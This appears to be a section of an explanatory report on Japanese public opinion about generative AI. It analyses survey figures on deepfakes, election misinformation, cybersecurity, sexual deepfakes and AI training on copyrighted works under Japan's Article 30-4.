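The Commission's secretariat combined the second and third answers and reported that about 60% wanted "appropriate" use. One could just as well combine the first two and report that half of users want to use AI widely. The secretariat's grouping also hides age differences. The secretariat noted no marked difference by age in these answers, but 11.7% of teenage boys wanted to check the safety first, compared with 39.8% of men aged 70 and over. About 22% of men and 13% of women wanted active use.

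About 57% of users said generative AI had improved their lives, and 1.5% said it had made them worse. But nearly 60% worried about the spread of false information, and similar shares worried about privacy violations and a decline in their own ability to think. The most common harm users had personally noticed was spending less time thinking for themselves, reported by 23.2% overall and 43.7% among teenage girls.

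A law could address some of these worries, such as what companies do with personal data, more easily than others, such as whether people think for themselves. When the Commission asked users what would make them use AI more, they most often wanted more accurate results, followed by better safety. Safety rules might therefore increase use among people who are holding back. However, the Commission surveyed only users and didn't ask whether the law should be stricter, so its results don't show how far the wider public wants AI restricted.

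In November 2026, a large majority wanted the government to do more about a related danger, cyberattacks that expose personal information. Jiji Press interviewed about 1,140 adults, and 76.9% said the central government should be more involved in companies' efforts to prevent such attacks, while 9.5% disagreed and 13.6% were undecided (*76 Pct of Japanese Back Greater Govt Role in Cybersecurity*, 2026).

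Jiji links the rise in such breaches to AI, but its question was about company security, not AI regulation. "More involved" could mean binding rules and fines, or technical help and money, which most companies would welcome. A person could want any of these and still want Japan to be the easiest country to develop AI in. People may also support more involvement without strongly fearing AI. In the Melbourne and KPMG survey two years earlier, people in Japan were among the least concerned of the 47 nationalities about AI's cybersecurity risks, though the recent attacks may have changed that.

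## What do people think about deepfakes, false information and copyright?

Large majorities in Japan want legal limits on AI-made falsehoods and on the use of copyrighted works to train AI. In a 2024 postal survey, 89% wanted the government to regulate AI-generated misinformation by law. In another postal survey in 2025, 83% wanted stronger rules for AI companies that train on copyrighted works without permission. Both shares are well above the 69.4% who wanted stricter regulation of AI development in Kyodo's 2023 poll. Wording probably explains part of the difference, because the newer questions named a particular harm and apparently mentioned no downside to preventing it.

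### The Yomiuri surveys

The Yomiuri Shimbun, a national newspaper, ran the 2024 survey by post in March and April. According to The Japan News' *89% seek regulation of AI-generated misinformation in Japan* (2024), 86% of respondents feared the manipulation of public opinion, now that AI has made false information easier to produce. Asked how much misinformation would influence voting, 28% answered "greatly" and 61% "somewhat". The table shows the most common answers to three other questions, for which respondents could give more than one answer.

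| Concerns about generative AI | Hoped-for benefits | Fields that should not use it |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal misuse: 65% | More efficient work: 53% | News reporting: 36% |
| Unintended spread of false information: 63% | Help with labour shortages: 45% | Elections: 33% |
| Spread of false information: 60% | Lower costs: 35% | Security and defence: 33% |
| Weaker ability to think and judge: 50% | Fewer human errors: 35% | The judiciary, child-rearing, culture and the arts: 31% each |

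Many people wanted a law and also expected to gain from AI. Of the respondents, 89% wanted regulation and 53% hoped for more efficient work, so at least 42% held both views. Few wanted to keep AI out of whole areas of life. Even for elections, at least 56% wanted a law against AI misinformation but didn't say that generative AI should be kept out of elections.

The 89% who agree that a law is necessary could still disagree about what it should contain. Lawmakers would have to decide who judges whether something is false, and whether to punish the person who posts a fake, the platform that spreads it or the company whose AI made it.

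Support was lower in an earlier Yomiuri poll, from November 2023. Asia News Network's *Poll* (2023) reported that three-quarters of respondents said the government needed to act against harmful AI-generated fake videos, while 17% said it didn't. Support may have grown over the following months, but the two results don't prove it, because Yomiuri completed the first poll in three days and the second by post over several weeks, and asked about "measures" in the first and legal regulation in the second.

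The latest figure comes from *91 Prozent der Menschen in Japan fürchten Manipulation durch KI‑generierte Falschinformationen* (Ziegler, 2026), which reported on 15 October that 91% of people in a Yomiuri survey feared manipulation through AI-made false information. The date suggests that this was the newspaper's survey on the media, which in 2025 it also published in mid-October, just before Japan's Newspaper Week. If both surveys asked the same question of about 2,000 people, the rise from 86% to 91% is too large to be due to chance. The rise is still small, since fear was already so common in 2024 that it had little room to grow. The new figure doesn't update the earlier 89% figure, because people can fear manipulation without wanting a law.

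In Yomiuri's 2025 media survey, 91% of respondents worried that false information on social media could influence election results, according to Asia News Network's *Over 90% of Japanese concerned about misinformation, disinformation on social media* (2025). The same share were concerned about misleadingly edited clips of candidates' speeches and debates. Anyone can make such clips with ordinary editing software, so much of the worry about false information would exist without AI.

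### Deepfakes in the white paper

In the fiscal 2025 survey by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, the most widely felt risk of AI was mistaking a deepfake, or an AI-made picture of a place or person that doesn't exist, for something real. In Japan, 74.9% of respondents saw this as a risk, up from 62.2% a year earlier. These figures come from the ministry's 2026 white paper. The table shows five of the eleven risks, and its last two columns leave out people who answered "don't know".

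| Risk | Saw a risk, fiscal 2024 | Saw a risk, fiscal 2025 | Don't know, fiscal 2024 | Don't know, fiscal 2025 | Saw a risk, of those with an opinion, fiscal 2024 | Saw a risk, of those with an opinion, fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaking fakes for reality | 62.2% | 74.9% | 20.5% | 9.9% | 78% | 83% |
| Bad AI decisions that harm life or property | 61.7% | 73.2% | 20.4% | 10.5% | 77% | 82% |
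| Criminal use of AI | 64.5% | 71.5% | 20.6% | 11.6% | 81% | 81% |
| Output that resembles an original work | 60.2% | 71.0% | 20.9% | 11.2% | 76% | 80% |
| Leaks of what people type in | 64.0% | 65.0% | 21.8% | 12.5% | 82% | 74% |

The "saw a risk" figures combine a strong answer with a milder one. For deepfakes, 40.1% felt the risk strongly and 34.8% chose "if anything, a risk". Slightly more people, 41.2%, felt the risk of criminal use strongly, so deepfakes rank first only when the two answers are added.

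Concern rose by 1 to 13 points on all ten risks that the ministry had asked about before. Over the same year, "don't know" answers fell from 20–22% to 10–13%. Most of the increase in concern therefore came from people forming an opinion rather than from people who had previously seen no risk. Among those with an opinion, concern hardly changed on five of the ten risks. It rose by 4 to 6 points on four, including deepfakes, and fell by about 8 points on leaks.

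The addition of teenagers, who made up a sixth of the sample, can't explain the rise in the share of people who see deepfakes as a risk. Even if every teenager had seen them as a risk, the share among adults would still have been about 70%, almost eight points higher than the year before.

#### Why use and concern rose together

The ministry suggests that awareness of the risks may be spreading as more people use AI. People who have never seen a chatbot give a wrong answer, or an image generator produce a convincing photograph, may not know how likely either is. After trying these tools, they can answer the question, and most people who answer see a risk. This explanation fits the drop in "don't know" answers, but the ministry compared two separate samples, so it can't tell from them whether individuals became more worried after they started using AI.

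People also have little reason to stop using AI because of deepfakes. Refusing to use a chatbot might protect someone's personal data, but it won't stop a stranger from making a fake video. Consistent with this, as AI use grew, people with an opinion became less worried about leaks, which they can partly prevent, and more worried about deepfakes made by others.

The news may also have raised concern. The survey coincided with a general election campaign in which fake videos were circulating, and these could have made people more alert to deepfakes even if use had not grown.

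Mistaking fakes for reality was also the top risk in the United States, Germany and China, but the shares there were lower, between 62% and 69%. Japan's higher share is compatible with the low nervousness Japanese respondents reported in Ipsos' polls, because people can recognise a risk without feeling anxious about it.

In an interview included in the white paper, Shinichi Yamaguchi, a professor at the International University of Japan who studies false information, told Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications that knowledge about generative AI had grown far less than its use. He called for education for people of all ages, not only children. He said fakes also do indirect harm by making people stop to question whether true information is real. As fakes become harder to spot by eye, he expects people to depend on AI tools to detect them.

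### False information in elections

Voters encountered deepfakes and other AI-generated political videos during the general election of 8 February 2026. One fake video showed two party leaders beside a communist-style red logo, according to The Decoder, a news site about AI. A YouTube channel of AI-generated grandmothers ranting about politics drew nearly six million views.

Many voters believed the false information they saw. Morihiro Ogasawara, a professor at Toyo University, surveyed 1,793 voters aged 18 to 79 online in the two days after the polls closed. Jiji Press' *False Info Perceived as True by Many Voters in Japan Election* (2026) reported that 921 of them had come across at least one of five confirmed pieces of false information. About 80% of those 921 took it to be true, or roughly four in ten of all the voters surveyed. Some of the false information may not have involved AI,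 so the result shows how easily false claims mislead people in general.

Other surveys found smaller shares, about half. Yamaguchi put the share of people who believed false news at 51.5%. In May 2026, the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications surveyed 5,640 people aged 15 and over online. Of those who had seen false information, 48.4% thought it was correct or probably correct (*Publication of the Results of Survey on ICT Literacy*, 2026). The results depend heavily on which false claims researchers ask about, and Ogasawara chose claims that had been circulating only days before.

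People who have believed a fake usually don't know it, so polls about fear can't show who is vulnerable. Many people who say they fear manipulation may be thinking of other voters. Psychologists call this the third-person effect, the tendency to expect the media to sway others more than oneself.

#### What the public wants done, and what the law does

Remedies other than a law have about as much support as a law does. In a Yomiuri postal survey of 2,012 people in spring 2025, 84% worried about how false information on social media affects voting. In the same poll, 88% wanted more fact-checking, according to Asia Business Daily's *88% Respond That Strengthening Fact-Checking Is Necessary*, and 69% did not trust election information on social media, according to Asia News Network's *In Japan, social media facilitates spread of radical, dubious claims*. That autumn, 82% told Yomiuri they had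 high expectations of fact-checking by news outlets.

A newspaper has an interest in the answer when it asks whether newspapers should check facts, but a Foreign Ministry poll also found that people rely on the news media. In that poll, 68.0% of respondents felt that disinformation on international affairs was spreading online. Of these, 87.8% said they used Japanese news organisations to check whether information was true, as Jiji Press' *70 Pct of Japanese Sense Foreign Information Manipulation* (2026) reported. Respondents in these surveys didn't have to choose between fact-checking and regulation, so the results can't show which they would prefer if a law also restricted legitimate speech.

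Parliament faced that trade-off in 2026. Publishing falsehoods about a candidate to prevent their election was already a crime. On 23 June, ruling and opposition parties agreed on an amendment to the election law that would tighten the rules on fake videos, and they expected to pass it in the same session. J-CAST News' *選挙での中傷動画根絶は出来るか、国会で与野党が法案成立で合意* (2026) describes an AI-made fake of a speech by Takaichi and notes that lawmakers could not ban all videos during a campaign because of freedom of expression. It warns that there might still be confusion in elections. The Yomiuri results from 2024 suggest that voters would accept a limited approach, since most wanted a law but only a third wanted generative AI kept out of elections.

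#### Sexual deepfakes

None of these polls shows what people think about sexual deepfakes, which put a real person's face or body into pornographic images. The 74.9% in the white paper comes from a question about the risk of believing that a fake is real. It doesn't measure concern about sexual deepfakes, which can humiliate their victims even when every viewer knows they are fake.

Police and prosecutors have relied on general offences, such as defamation and distributing obscene images. These mainly cover sharing images, so someone who makes one and keeps it private may commit neither offence. Since April 2025, the largest online platforms have had to respond promptly when people ask them to remove posts that violate their rights.

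### Copyright and AI training

Japan's copyright law is unusually favourable to AI developers. Article 30-4 of the Copyright Act, in force since 2019, allows anyone to use a work without permission if the purpose is not to enjoy the thoughts or feelings it expresses. Data analysis counts as such a purpose, so a company can copy large numbers of novels or pictures to train an AI system, even for profit. The article doesn't apply if the use would unreasonably harm the copyright holder's interests. It also doesn't cover what the system later produces, so a user who publishes an AI-made picture that copies an existing one can still infringe copyright.

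In March 2024 the Agency for Cultural Affairs, which is responsible for copyright, published guidance on how these rules apply to AI. For example, a developer who trains a system to reproduce the creative expression in particular works can't rely on Article 30-4. The agency had received about 25,000 comments on a draft in three weeks, many from people worried about creators' rights. Creators had expressed similar fears in a 2023 online survey by Arts Workers Japan, an association of performers and other artists. More than nine in ten of the roughly 25,000 respondents worried that AI would harm them, for instance by infringing their rights.

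Such numbers show that many creators are worried, but not what share of the public agrees, because people who feel threatened are more likely to respond. Suppose one person in ten strongly opposes AI training on copyrighted works. If one in 1,000 opponents comments, but only one in 50,000 other people does, opponents will send about 85% of the comments, and collecting ten times as many wouldn't correct this bias.

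#### Polls of the general public

Yomiuri's postal surveys are much better evidence, and they show that the wider public also wants stronger protection. In 2024, 82% said the copyright law needed revision to prevent unauthorised use of copyrighted works, The Japan News reported. In 2025, 83% wanted stronger rules for AI companies on training with news articles and other copyrighted works without permission, and 15% did not. Yomiuri sent the second survey to 3,000 voters across the country, and 68% gave valid answers, Asia News Network reported. The margin of error is about two points, too small to cast doubt on the majority.

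Question wording is a bigger concern. "Without permission" sounds like wrongdoing, and people who don't know about Article 30-4 may assume that such training is illegal. Support might have been lower if Yomiuri had explained that the law allows this training and that a ban could make Japanese AI systems worse or more expensive. Yomiuri also has a stake, because Japan's association of newspaper publishers wants AI companies to get permission before training on articles. Given the size of the gap, a majority would probably still support stronger rules if the question were neutral, but that majority might be well below 83%.

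#### Do AI users respect copyright themselves?

Few people in Japan who have used generative AI say they are careful about copyright when they use it. The ministry asked them what they were careful about and let them choose several answers.

| What users take care over | Japan | United States | Germany | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking by other means that the output is correct | 38.2% | 35.6% | 35.6% | 44.7% |
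| The data they enter | 25.6% | 37.3% | 28.6% | 51.9% |
| Copyright and other intellectual property | 14.6% | 33.5% | 33.9% | 40.4% |
| Understanding the privacy policy and terms of use | 11.1% | 28.2% | 21.0% | 39.6% |
| Nothing in particular | 24.6% | 12.1% | 10.6% | 2.1% |

Users in Japan check facts slightly more often than Americans and Germans do, so general carelessness doesn't fully explain the low figure for copyright. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications suggests that people in the other countries pay attention to more issues because AI use is more widespread there.

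What people use AI for may matter as much. About 28% of users in Japan have made images or video with it, compared with 54% in the United States, 63% in Germany and 60% in China. Copyright is a more obvious problem when generating a cartoon character than when translating an email. Japan's users are about half as likely as those in the other countries to have made images or video, and between a third and a half as likely to take care over copyright. The difference in use could explain much of the gap in care, though the ministry didn't report how careful image-makers were.

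The 14.6% is also consistent with the 83% who want stronger rules. Yomiuri surveyed voters, many of whom don't use AI, and asked what AI companies should be allowed to do with other people's work. The ministry asked users about their own habits. Someone who doesn't think about copyright while using a chatbot may still want the company behind it to ask authors for permission.
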